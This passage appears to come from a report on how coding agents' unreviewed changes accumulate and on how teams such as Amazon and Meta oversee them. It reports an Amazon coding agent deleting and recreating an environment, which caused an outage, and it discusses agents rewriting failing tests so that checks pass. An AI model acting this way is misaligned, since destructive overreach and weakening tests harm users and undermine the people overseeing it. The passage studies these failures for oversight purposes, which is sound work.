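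ChainSWE also carries failed fixes forward, which helps explain why the gap is so large. When the researchers could trace a later failure to one shared file, the earlier fix had done too little about nine times as often as it had done too much. In MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later fix by the agent changed the right file correctly but failed because the supporting changes were missing.

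In ChainSWE, the agents' average score rose only from 36.5 to 36.9 percent when they kept the whole conversation from one bug to the next. GPT-5.5 gained 4.6 points and the other models gained almost nothing. This suggests that forgetting earlier work may not be the main reason Pan and colleagues' agents, which began each task in a fresh session, did badly.

### Do the two experiments contradict each other?

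All the agent code in CodeThread had passed the existing tests before the follow-on task began, but it still lowered performance on that task by 5.1 points. In SWE-Maintain, agent code that had passed its tests caused no measurable drop.

Chance may explain some of this conflict. If CodeThread's runs were independent, its margin of error would be about 1.6 points either way, giving a drop of between 3.5 and 6.7 points. That range just overlaps with SWE-Maintain's result for new tasks alone, which includes drops of up to 3.8 points. CodeThread's real margin is wider, because several models worked on the same tasks. However, CodeThread also requires existing behaviour to keep working, so it is closer to SWE-Maintain's stricter standard, and the results don't overlap on that standard. There is probably a real difference between the two papers' results.

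Task size is the best-supported explanation. In SWE-bench Verified, the follow-on change touches an average of 1.2 files, much like the tasks in SWE-Maintain, and agent code lowered scores by 3.1 points across all runs. In SWE-bench Pro, the average is 5.2 files, and agent code lowered scores by 6.4 points. CodeThread's result for small tasks is therefore compatible with SWE-Maintain's result for new tasks. SWE-bench Pro also covers different projects and more programming languages, so size may not be the only reason for its larger drop.

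The choice of model clearly matters within CodeThread, where GPT-5 lost nothing overall and GLM 4.7 lost almost ten points. Pan and colleagues tested only two models, both newer than the four in CodeThread. Those two may write code that is easy to build on, and newer models may do so in general. Nobody has run the same models through both experiments, so we don't know whether differences between models explain the conflicting results.

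Differences in how the two studies selected cases could contribute to the gap between their results. CodeThread excludes agent code that already does any part of what the next task's tests require. SWE-Maintain excludes only the ten tasks that the agent had solved completely, so it keeps cases in which an earlier change gave the next one a head start. In 53 pairs with sound starting code, the agent succeeded only when it started from its own history, and this was more likely when its earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed.

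The tasks in SWE-Maintain that start from sound code are also easier. When agents started from the developers' history, they resolved 54.3 percent of these tasks, compared with 23.7 percent of the rest. An agent that solves an easy task in 17 lines may write nearly the same code as the developers, which leaves little room for its code to make the next change harder. These are plausible reasons for the disagreement, but nobody can say how large their effect is without knowing why CodeThread lost almost half its tasks.

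Code that passes its tests can still cause trouble through behaviour the tests don't cover. *ChainSWE* and SWE-Maintain both contain examples, such as the scheduling library in which an agent fixed a missing name only where the current tests checked for it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines how 77 suspicious patches that had passed the benchmark's tests differed from the developers' patches. Of these, 46.8 percent did much the same as the developers' patches but in a slightly different way, and 27.3 percent changed more behaviour.

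But SWE-Maintain's sound starting code can hide such differences too, so this explains the disagreement only if later tasks run into them more often in CodeThread. That seems likely, because each follow-on task in CodeThread comes from a real problem that the existing tests had missed and builds on functions the agent has just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks are unrelated to the earlier ones. Neither team measured how often later tasks depended on untested behaviour.

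The number of earlier changes can't explain why the results differ. CodeThread found that a single agent change made the next change harder, while SWE-Maintain found no such effect after one or two changes that passed their tests.

Training data might also affect the results. Models may have been trained on these public projects, including the developers' eventual fixes, and the original code could help them recall those fixes. Pan and colleagues argue that this would have given the developers' history an advantage even where the agent's code passed its tests, but they found no such advantage. CodeThread has no comparable check.

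On current evidence, unfinished or faulty earlier work hinders later changes more than agent code that passes its tests does, and its effect is better established. Such passing code seems to do little harm on small Python tasks, but on larger tasks it may lower scores by several points, depending on the model.

### Messy code that behaves the same

Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of how the code is written, because an agent's version may also behave differently in ways that no test covers. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* comes closer, by comparing a cleaner and a messier version of each of six codebases. Trivedi and Schmitt had agents make three tidy codebases messier by merging functions, copying logic and adding dead code, and clean up three others that had grown messy over time. They checked that both versions of each codebase passed the same tests, or slightly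 adapted ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3 percent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 percent on the messier code, so cleanliness made no real difference to success. But the agent did less work on the cleaner code, reading 7 percent fewer tokens, writing 8.5 percent fewer and returning 34 percent less often to files it had already edited.

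Most of the reduction in tokens came from tasks that involved several parts of a program. In one, the messy version had two functions of several hundred lines each. The clean version split them into named helpers that the agent could find with a text search, and the agent read 35 percent fewer tokens. In another, the clean-up added helpers around a complicated function but left the function itself alone, and the agent read 8 percent more. The average reduction of 7 percent is also small compared with ordinary variation. Across ten identical attempts, the highest token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest.

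Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, and they chose the projects and wrote the tasks themselves. Their finding of no effect on success is more credible because their employer would have hoped for an effect. But more than 90 percent of the tests passed on both sides of the comparison, so the tasks may have been too easy to show a difference.

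Pan and colleagues reached a similar result by measuring six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size, complexity and how many other parts of the program they affected. None was linked to failures that occurred only on the agent's own history. But there were only 36 such failures, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. CodeThread also found no link with standard complexity measures, and Orlanski's team found none between erosion and success at the next checkpoint.

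These results suggest that a team shouldn't rely on complexity scores to predict whether an agent's next change will work. Code debt may show up first as higher computing costs, but that effect isn't consistent. In SWE-Maintain, agents that succeeded from both histories used only about 3 percent more tokens on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Human maintainers and longer series

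All of these experiments measure how well agents work with agent-written code. A person fixing the same code may have more trouble, or different trouble. An agent can search for every copy of a delivery rule in seconds and doesn't get tired of reading a 240-line function. Patel and colleagues left out human maintainers because including them would have meant recruiting many developers.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, other developers extended the resulting code without AI help. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI-assisted code and the rest in how long the extension took or in the quality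 of the result.

This result is mildly reassuring, but the experiment took place in late 2024, when most assistants completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat. A person decided what to keep and presumably understood most of it. The result may not apply to a codebase where agents have written all the changes and nobody has read them.

The series in these experiments are also short. CodeThread has two steps, SWE-Maintain has three, and ChainSWE's longest chain has five. In SWE-Maintain, the gap on new tasks grew by 3.2 points from the second task to the third. That growth must eventually slow, because the gap can't exceed the share of tasks agents would have solved from the developers' code. At a constant rate, the gap would pass 150 points by the fiftieth task. The growth could even reverse if agents repaired old failures, but no paired experiment has run long enough to show when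 it would slow or reverse.

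## How much agent code is merged unreviewed, and what follows

In the experiments on inherited code, every change an agent made went straight into the next task's starting code. Real projects are usually more selective, but it's hard to say how much more. Published estimates of the share of agent pull requests that people merge without a second person's review range from under 2 percent to nearly 80 percent. Most of that spread comes from how researchers count, so each figure is hard to interpret without knowing its counting rule.

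### Two small samples of public projects

Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of what coding agents visibly do on GitHub, checks whether merged agent pull requests had a human reviewer. Its main figure covers repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. Amplifying found no human reviewer on 44.3 percent of 230 such pull requests from 7 May to 5 June 2026, and on 54.5 percent of 268 from 16 July to 14 August.

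The samples are small, so each figure has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the ten-point rise has a margin of about nine. The mix of agents also changed, with the second sample adding ZCode, which had a human reviewer on only 13.3 percent of its pull requests. For the five agents that count towards the main figure and have published rates in both periods, the average share of pull requests without a human reviewer rose only from 44 to 48 percent.

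Review rates differ far more between agents than between the two periods. In the second sample, people reviewed 79.5 percent of GitHub Copilot's pull requests but only 32 percent of those from OpenAI's Codex. Amplifying draws up to 120 pull requests per agent, usually one from each repository, and its main figure appears to pool them. If so, rarely used agents count as much as popular ones, and small projects as much as large ones. That gives a broad view of how projects behave, but it doesn't estimate the share of all agent changes that people merge unreviewed. Amplifying describes the index as a preview whose numbers may still change.

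### Whose account opens the pull request

Review records also miss some human checking. Suppose the web shop's developer has Codex correct the delivery rule on her own computer. She reads the changed line, submits it from her own account and merges it. GitHub shows no reviewer, although a person has read the whole change. If she assigns the same task to Copilot, Copilot's bot account opens the pull request, and her reading of the same line can count as a review because she is not the pull request's author.

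In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests from the same popular repositories over the same periods and counted those merged without a comment or review from anyone except the creator and bots.

| Who opened the pull request | Merged | No other person took part |
|---|---:|---:|
| An agent's bot account | 4,751 | 1.7% |
| A person working with an agent | 19,263 | 79.0% |
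| A person, no agent detected | 140,042 | 19.8% |

Combining the two kinds of agent pull request would give 64 percent, which describes neither kind. The 79 percent is the share of changes that involved no second person, not the share that nobody read. The records can't show whether the first person read the code closely, glanced at it or merged it unseen. Even a careful first reader is a weaker check than a colleague, because a developer who misunderstood the delivery rule when she wrote the request will probably accept code that repeats her mistake.

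A person still merges nearly all agent changes. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the same account submitted and merged 77.5 percent of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6 percent of merged human ones. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found 54 merges, or 0.24 percent, in which an agent's account appeared as the approver. In 33 of those, a person had finished reviewing before the bot merged. The other 21 had no recorded review, but people may have set up the automation that merged them. At least 32 of the 54 came from OpenAI's own repositories. Agents that merge their own work, as on Lopopolo's team, therefore seem rare in public projects.

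### How often people skip review for each other

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61.4 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests, merged or not. Codex supplied 21,799 of those pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). The 61.4 percent therefore reflects how people use Codex more than how they use agents in general.

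The difference almost disappears within the same projects. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found no review on 28.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 34.5 percent of people's. Many of the recorded reviews came from other agents, but a person took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of people's. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work in these repositories were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent of their comments on people's work.

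Among merged fixes for slow software, human fixes lacked approval from another account more often than agent fixes did. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that another account had approved 53 percent of human fixes and 35 percent of agent fixes, but projects merged 61 percent of the unapproved human fixes and only 12 percent of the unapproved agent fixes. By those figures, about 36 percent of merged human fixes had no outside approval, compared with 19 percent of merged agent fixes. Airbyte, a project for moving data between systems, merged 152 of 162 human fixes, though other accounts had approved only 17.

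Human baselines may also contain agents' work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) separates "silent" agent pull requests from disclosed ones, and counts 27,842 silent ones and 199,343 pull requests by people. If a study counted the silent ones as human work, about one in eight pull requests in its human baseline would come from an agent, which would make agents and people look more alike than they are.

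### More reviews, or shallower ones

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), one of two larger studies that followed review over time, found that people merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as the rate for human pull requests, which had stayed steady. This suggests that developers tried merging unchecked code for a while and then returned to their usual habits.

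Agarwal and colleagues warn against relying on that result, because it depends on how they classify the developer who started the agent. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, while 21.5 percent of human pull requests had no independent review. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if the developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study that followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both trends can be real if more changes get reviewed but each review is more superficial.

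In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found signs that code written with AI is reviewed less often in 2,135 repositories of AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of merged pull requests without detected AI use throughout the study period. The rate for pull requests with detected AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap vanished when every contributor counted equally, so it comes from a minority who submit many pull requests. Among the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

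By June 2026, review comments per thousand changed lines had also fallen, to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46 percent for the others. Since the decline was nearly as steep without detected AI use, reviewers may have had less time for everything, though some of those other pull requests probably contained undetected AI code. Bodkin and colleagues argue for audits of whether developers understand their own systems, and reviewers' falling attention supports their case. However, they also report that the gap disappears under a different weighting, which weakens it.

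Reviewing agents' code properly also seems to take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

### A company that doubled its output

Public repositories contain many abandoned experiments and one-person projects, so a company's internal records are a better guide to what happens when agents speed up a whole organisation. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

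| | From | To |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, but not all of this was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate of the tools' effect is a 1.46-fold gain. They are more certain that the tools raised output than by how much, because developers chose when to start using them and how much to use them. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more pull requests.

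The company's total volume of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Late in the period, the company began to let automated reviews approve some changes.

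The percentages understate how much code no colleague had looked at. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 by April 2026, so the number without human review grew roughly from

$$100 \times 0.11 = 11 \quad\text{to}\quad 310 \times 0.32 \approx 99$$

That is a ninefold increase, assuming the 89 and 68 percent apply to those two dates. People also reviewed more pull requests, about 211 compared with 89, but the total number of pull requests grew faster.

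### What a flat revert rate can miss

Despite all this, He, Agarwal and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell six points, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change went down slightly. If reviewers had been approving changes that obviously broke the product, that share should have gone up.

This is evidence against the most alarming prediction. It is much weaker evidence against slow damage, because developers revert a change when it causes a visible problem that they can trace to it. They don't revert a pull request for adding a third copy of the delivery threshold to the code. Old changes are also hard to undo, so a developer who finds a fault months later will usually write a new fix instead.

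Growth also pushes the revert rate down. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month, two of them are bad, and it takes three months to notice and revert them. If the team is then merging 200 changes a month, those two reverts make up 1 percent of the month's work instead of 2 percent, even though developers make mistakes as often as before. He and Agarwal's team estimate that, at the company's level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer were 1.4 times as high as without AI and pull requests overall were 1.8 times as high, so reverts made up a smaller share.

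Bug fixes increased the most. By the same estimate, each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 2.1 times as many new features. Perhaps agents gave people time to fix a backlog of old bugs, or perhaps the new code had more bugs. The researchers couldn't tell because they had no records from the company's issue tracker. They did not find that authors were especially likely to submit a bug fix within 14 days of an AI-written change.

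An ordinary fault can stay hidden for far longer than two weeks. In November 2026, Microsoft's Outlook and Teams failed for businesses around the world. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced the failure to a fix it had shipped in July, which made servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The faulty code had run worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so it isn't evidence about agents.

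Other researchers have tried to measure quality by how long code lasts before somebody changes it, with conflicting results. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which developers modified agents' code less often than human code, though a larger share of the modifications corrected mistakes. Another study, cited by He and Agarwal's team, found that agents' code changed more. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that measurement choices determine which result a study gets. A modest share of its own data is also mislabelled. An audit of 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents found that people had written 6.2 percent of them.

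Even a reliable figure for code survival would be ambiguous. Code can last because it works, because nobody needs it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

### Duplication and delivery stability across the industry

GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work, looks for slow damage more directly by counting copied code. With GitKraken, which sells tools for managing repositories, it analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that duplication was 81 percent higher than before AI tools, code reuse had fallen significantly, and technical debt was rising on eight measures of maintainability. AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of the total.

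The trend had started earlier. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarises a study of 211 million lines in which moved or refactored code fell from 25 percent of changes in 2021 to less than 10 percent in 2025, while copied code rose from 8 to 18 percent. Developers move code mainly to reorganise it or share it between parts of a program, so both results are consistent with the duplication that Orlanski's team observed when agents extended their own programs.

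But GitClear compares two periods, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed between them. A quick calculation shows how much AI would have to explain. Suppose the three quarters of commits without AI contain as much duplication as before, and call that amount 1. For the total to be 1.81, the AI-assisted quarter would need an amount $x$ such that

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25\,x = 1.81, \qquad x \approx 4.2$$

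AI-assisted commits would have to contain more than four times as much duplication as ordinary commits of similar size. That's possible, but it seems more likely that GitClear's count misses some AI-assisted commits, or that people have also started copying more.

GitClear's commercial interest is another reason for caution, since it measures code quality and gains customers when managers worry about it. But it also publishes favorable findings. In January 2026 it reported that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, along with 9 times as much *churn*, meaning code that is soon rewritten or deleted. GitClear adds that the fourfold productivity gain partly reflects which developers use AI most. The same caution applies to the churn, because developers who write more code also rewrite more.

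A 2024 survey of 39,000 professionals by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked AI adoption to 7.2 percent worse delivery stability, according to a blog post by Maric (2026). Stability here means how often a release causes a failure that the team has to repair. Teams under pressure to ship faster may both adopt AI and have more failures, so the survey can't show that AI was the cause. The survey, like Borg and colleagues' experiment, predates the wide use of agents that submit whole changes.

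The study by He and Agarwal's team gives better evidence of cause and effect because it compares developers with their own past, but its measures would barely detect duplicated code. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers applied this method to open-source projects that had adopted the coding tool Cursor, and also measured the code. Development sped up briefly, while code complexity increased over the long term.

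*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a registered plan for a much larger comparison, with results still pending. Agents powered by three models (GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5) will resolve issues that developers already resolved before 2021 in mature open-source projects, starting from the same code. Static analysis will then show whether the agents' or the developers' code has more technical debt, and whether debt grows faster from release to release when agents do the work.

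Registering the hypotheses and tests in advance makes it harder to pick out only the striking results later. But for each issue, the agent starts from the code the developers had at the time, not from its own earlier fixes, so Coppola and colleagues can add up the debt of many separate changes but won't see agents copying their own bad patterns. The models may also have seen the original fixes in training, which would make their code look more like the developers'.

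### Amazon's outages and the sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app were down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about this and other outages. According to its report, reposted by SoylentNews, the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

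The report also said that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon already had ordinary code review, but a separate approval for AI-generated code was new, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The company that He and Agarwal's team studied instead gave more of its reviewing to machines. The share of code written by AI there reached about 90 percent. If the share at Amazon is similar, almost every change by a less senior engineer would need the extra approval.

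An Amazon spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, for *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, that the meeting was a regular weekly operations review and "part of normal business". TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* carries the same statement. Amazon neither admits nor denies in either article that AI-assisted code had brought down the site. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026) reports that the briefing tied only some of the incidents to AI tools, and nobody outside the company knows which ones.

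One earlier failure has a clearer link to an agent. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to the Financial Times, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a cost calculator for customers for 13 hours. Amazon called this an "extremely limited event" that affected a single service in parts of mainland China. When reports have blamed its AI tools for outages, Amazon has tended to say that the tools had permissions they shouldn't have had. That's a reasonable diagnosis of this incident, because the agent did the damage with one destructive action that reviewing its source code wouldn't necessarily have prevented.

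People sometimes blame AI for failures it had no part in. The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 disrupted Fortnite, Reddit and many other services. According to *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026), its published cause was a *race condition*, in which the result depends on which of several processes finishes first. The race condition occurred in the automated system that manages internet addresses, and the system erased the address of a database service. Hall warns that people who blame every outage on a language model will overlook the mechanism that caused it.

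Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that Amazon has since revised its engineering guidelines to put results for customers ahead of how much AI its engineers use.

### Why post-mortems name a single change

None of the public accounts of these failures traces one to agent changes that accumulated over time. Each describes a single trigger, such as a faulty deployment, a destructive command or a bug in one fix. There is therefore no documented case of the outcome people fear most from unreviewed maintenance, in which many small, individually harmless changes together bring down a working product.

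That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a post-mortem normally starts from the change that triggered the failure. Suppose forty agent changes have spread the shop's delivery threshold across ten files, and a developer then raises it to 60 euros in nine of them. Customers see one price in the basket and another at the checkout. The team will conclude in the post-mortem that the developer missed a file, and will correct that file. They may not mention the forty earlier changes, which made the mistake possible. To find such a pattern, somebody would have to trace the affected code's whole history and check which of those changes a person had read.

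## Oversight for a sequence of changes

A reviewer compares one pull request with the code as it stands that day and cannot know whether later changes will rely on something the pull request removes. Several changes can therefore cause a fault together even though each approval was reasonable at the time, so a team needs some checks that cover more than one change.

### Three reasonable changes that remove a safeguard

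Suppose the web shop accepts each discount voucher only once. The checkout page looks up whether somebody has already used the voucher. The payment step, which comes next, looks it up again. Over one summer, agents make three changes:

| Change | Why it looked reasonable |
|---|---|
| May: remove the second lookup as a duplicate | Every order still passed through the checkout page |
| June: add a "buy again" button that goes straight to the payment step | Repeat orders couldn't include a voucher |
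| July: let customers enter a voucher on repeat orders | The design document still said that the payment step rejects used vouchers |

A customer can now use the same voucher on any number of repeat orders. Reverting any one of the three changes would remove the fault. The July reviewer had the best chance of noticing it, but the missing lookup had been in a file that the July pull request didn't touch, and the deleted code was no longer there to see. The tests still pass because the checkout page rejects used vouchers and, in May, the agent deleted the second lookup's test along with the lookup.

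Nobody can review every combination of changes, because two hundred changes form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. But a team can ask whether the current version of the code still enforces the rule, since there is only one current version, however many changes led to it.

Something similar happened with changes made by people at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces it back nine years. Knight's order router had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code and didn't retest Power Peg. In 2012, it wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (an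 on-off setting) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers.

On 1 August 2012, orders with that flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without the counter, it did not stop sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Moving the counter had done no harm while Power Peg was off. Reusing the flag would have been safe without the old code, and missing one server would normally have left only that server without a new feature.

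How often this happens is unknown. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) is a dataset of security flaws that several commits introduced together in Python packages, and that tools checking one commit at a time can miss. It reports that 23 of the 30 candidates examined fitted this pattern. But the researchers had picked those 30 because many different commits had written the faulty lines, so that proportion is weak evidence of how common the pattern is among security flaws in general.

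### Keeping the tests from every earlier task

The easiest way to check a sequence of changes is to run the tests from all earlier tasks before each merge. In Sagenschneider's Spring application, this would have exposed failures that testing only each new rule missed.

Old tests tend to cover only the routes that existed when they were written. In the shop, a test that checks whether the checkout page rejects a used voucher would miss the "buy again" route. A test of the outcome, checking that no voucher appears on two paid orders, would catch the fault if it tried every route. Agents may help test more routes. GitHub describes a demonstration where agents played a simple platform game thousands of times to look for regressions in how it worked for players, and suggests the same approach for multi-step forms.

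Running everything gets slower as the codebase grows. If each change adds tests that take two seconds, a full run takes 33 minutes after 1,000 changes, and all the runs up to then add up to

$$2 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 1000) \approx 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 278 \text{ hours}$$

of computing. A team that wants results within a minute reaches its limit after 30 changes unless it runs tests in parallel. Many teams would instead run only the tests related to the changed files before a merge, and the full set every night. That is a sensible compromise, but the tests it postpones are the ones most likely to catch a fault between distant parts of the program.

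Some tests also have to be removed because requirements change. If the shop decides to let customers use a voucher twice, the old test is wrong. A gate that never let anyone remove a test would eventually stop the product from changing, so someone has to decide which failures are regressions and which result from new requirements.

### Changes to the tests and the rules

An agent that can rewrite a failing test can get past any check that relies on tests. It may do this without bad intent. In the May change, for example, the test checked a lookup that the agent had good reason to think unnecessary. A team can therefore require a person to separately approve any change that deletes an existing test or alters what it expects, while still letting agents add new tests. The approver should ask whether the requirement has changed. If it hasn't, as in May, the test stays and the agent has to keep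 the lookup.

Meta uses a crude version of this rule in RADAR, a system that lets some automated changes merge without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that RADAR bars sources of automated changes from this route if their names contain certain words, such as "test", so that a person looks at automated changes to the test infrastructure. This filter is easy to apply but will miss a source that changes tests under another name.

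Permissions and instruction files deserve the same treatment, because each affects many later changes. Amazon says it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems after its coding agent Kiro deleted an environment in December 2025. Anthropic tightened control over the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model after an instruction to keep replies short made the model's coding worse "in combination with other prompt changes". It now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to these instructions, and to remove lines one at a time to measure each line's effect. This tests the combination as well as the new line, but it requires many model runs, which reading the new line would not.

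Separate approval does not address faults in ordinary code. It also becomes a formality if it covers too many changes. Almost every new feature adds tests, so requiring human approval for all test changes would bring back the queue that the team wanted to avoid.

### Matching review to possible harm

Meta's RADAR is the most detailed published example of matching the amount of review to a change's risk. Meta needed such a system because changes per developer had risen by 51 percent in a year, lines per change had more than doubled, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

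A statistical model first scores how likely each change is to cause a production incident. Automated sources with a good record may skip human review for the safest half of all changes, and most other automated sources only for the safest fifth. Changes that people write can usually skip it only if they are in the safest twentieth. A language model then reads the change and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every part of it is safe. A person reviews the change if there is any sign of a bug or security problem. Recurring tasks given to Meta's coding agent must also have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and people must rarely have reverted or rejected their changes.

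RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and these changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues caution that this isn't a causal estimate, because RADAR gets the safe changes. Their description of the risk score shows how much selection alone can do. In one example, it flags the riskiest 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The incident rate among the other changes, compared with the flagged ones, is then

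$$\frac{0.4 / 0.9}{0.6 / 0.1} \approx 0.07$$

or about one fourteenth, before anyone has reviewed anything. So the low incident rate shows that Meta can pick out harmless changes, which is useful in itself, but not that automated review of a given change is as safe as human review. The paper's claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%" can't be right as stated either, since nothing can fall by more than 100 percent.

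The score rates each change alone, which is a weakness for maintenance. The language model counts refactoring that leaves behaviour unchanged as a sign of safety, and removing the shop's duplicate lookup would have looked like that kind of refactoring. The 60-day record covers many changes, but only those from one source. If three agents contribute equally to a fault, investigators will probably blame only the last one.

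Amazon has instead reportedly set the level of review according to the system being changed. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers must get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. According to The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems*, some teams had reportedly skipped or relaxed the two-reviewer rule, and directors and vice-presidents must now audit their teams' production changes.

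Amazon disputes the Financial Times's report that it introduced a rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon told Fortune that less senior engineers need no such approval. In its own statement, Amazon says that only one of the outages involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. But according to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times found that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. None of these accounts covers whether the 90-day reset reduced outages, so the reset is evidence only of what a large company considers prudent.

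### Reading the total difference

To see the voucher fault, a reviewer has to look at the three changes together. Version control makes this easy to arrange. A team marks the last version that a person understood, then periodically asks for the difference between that version and the current one:

```
git diff understood-april main
```

The result leaves out everything that later changes undid or replaced, so it is usually shorter than the pull requests combined. The shop's reviewer would see in one document a lookup removed from the payment step, a new route to that step, and a voucher field on that route.

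The difference can still be too long to review. OpenAI's product grew by more than 9,000 lines per working day, or about 47,000 a week. At that size, a reviewer would do better to start from a short list of rules that must always hold, such as who may issue refunds and when a voucher is valid, and trace where the current code enforces each one. An agent can draft the trace, so the reviewer can check a few dozen lines instead of 47,000. This method finds only violations of the listed rules.

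Experience with the Linux kernel suggests that even reviewing a whole feature at once has limits. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) analysed more than 30,000 commits and found that those introducing vulnerabilities were much larger and more varied than those fixing them. In a spot check of 23 large commits that introduced vulnerabilities, many were careful, well-reviewed work. Often developers had combined a series of patches into one commit, and reviewers missed the flaw even though they had seen the parts together.

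Reviews of the total difference are easy to postpone, so a team can also limit how many changes can be merged into the main code between reviews. With a limit of 100, agents merging 14 changes a day would have to stop after about seven working days unless somebody had done the review. Meta's daily limits, which range from 10 to 2,000 changes for each recurring agent task, slow merging but don't stop unread changes from piling up. A task limited to 10 changes a day could still merge 600 in 60 days.

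A limit on the number of changes gives agents and developers a reason to make bigger ones, so it is better to weight each change by the harm it could do. A documentation fix might count as zero and a change to payment code as ten. However changes are counted, the limit causes the waiting that Lopopolo's team set out to avoid. It suits a payment system better than an internal tool, and a team could apply it only to the payment code.

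### Random audits

An audit examines a sample of changes after the merge. Suppose agents have merged 200 changes, five of which are faulty, and an auditor reads 20 of them chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one faulty change is

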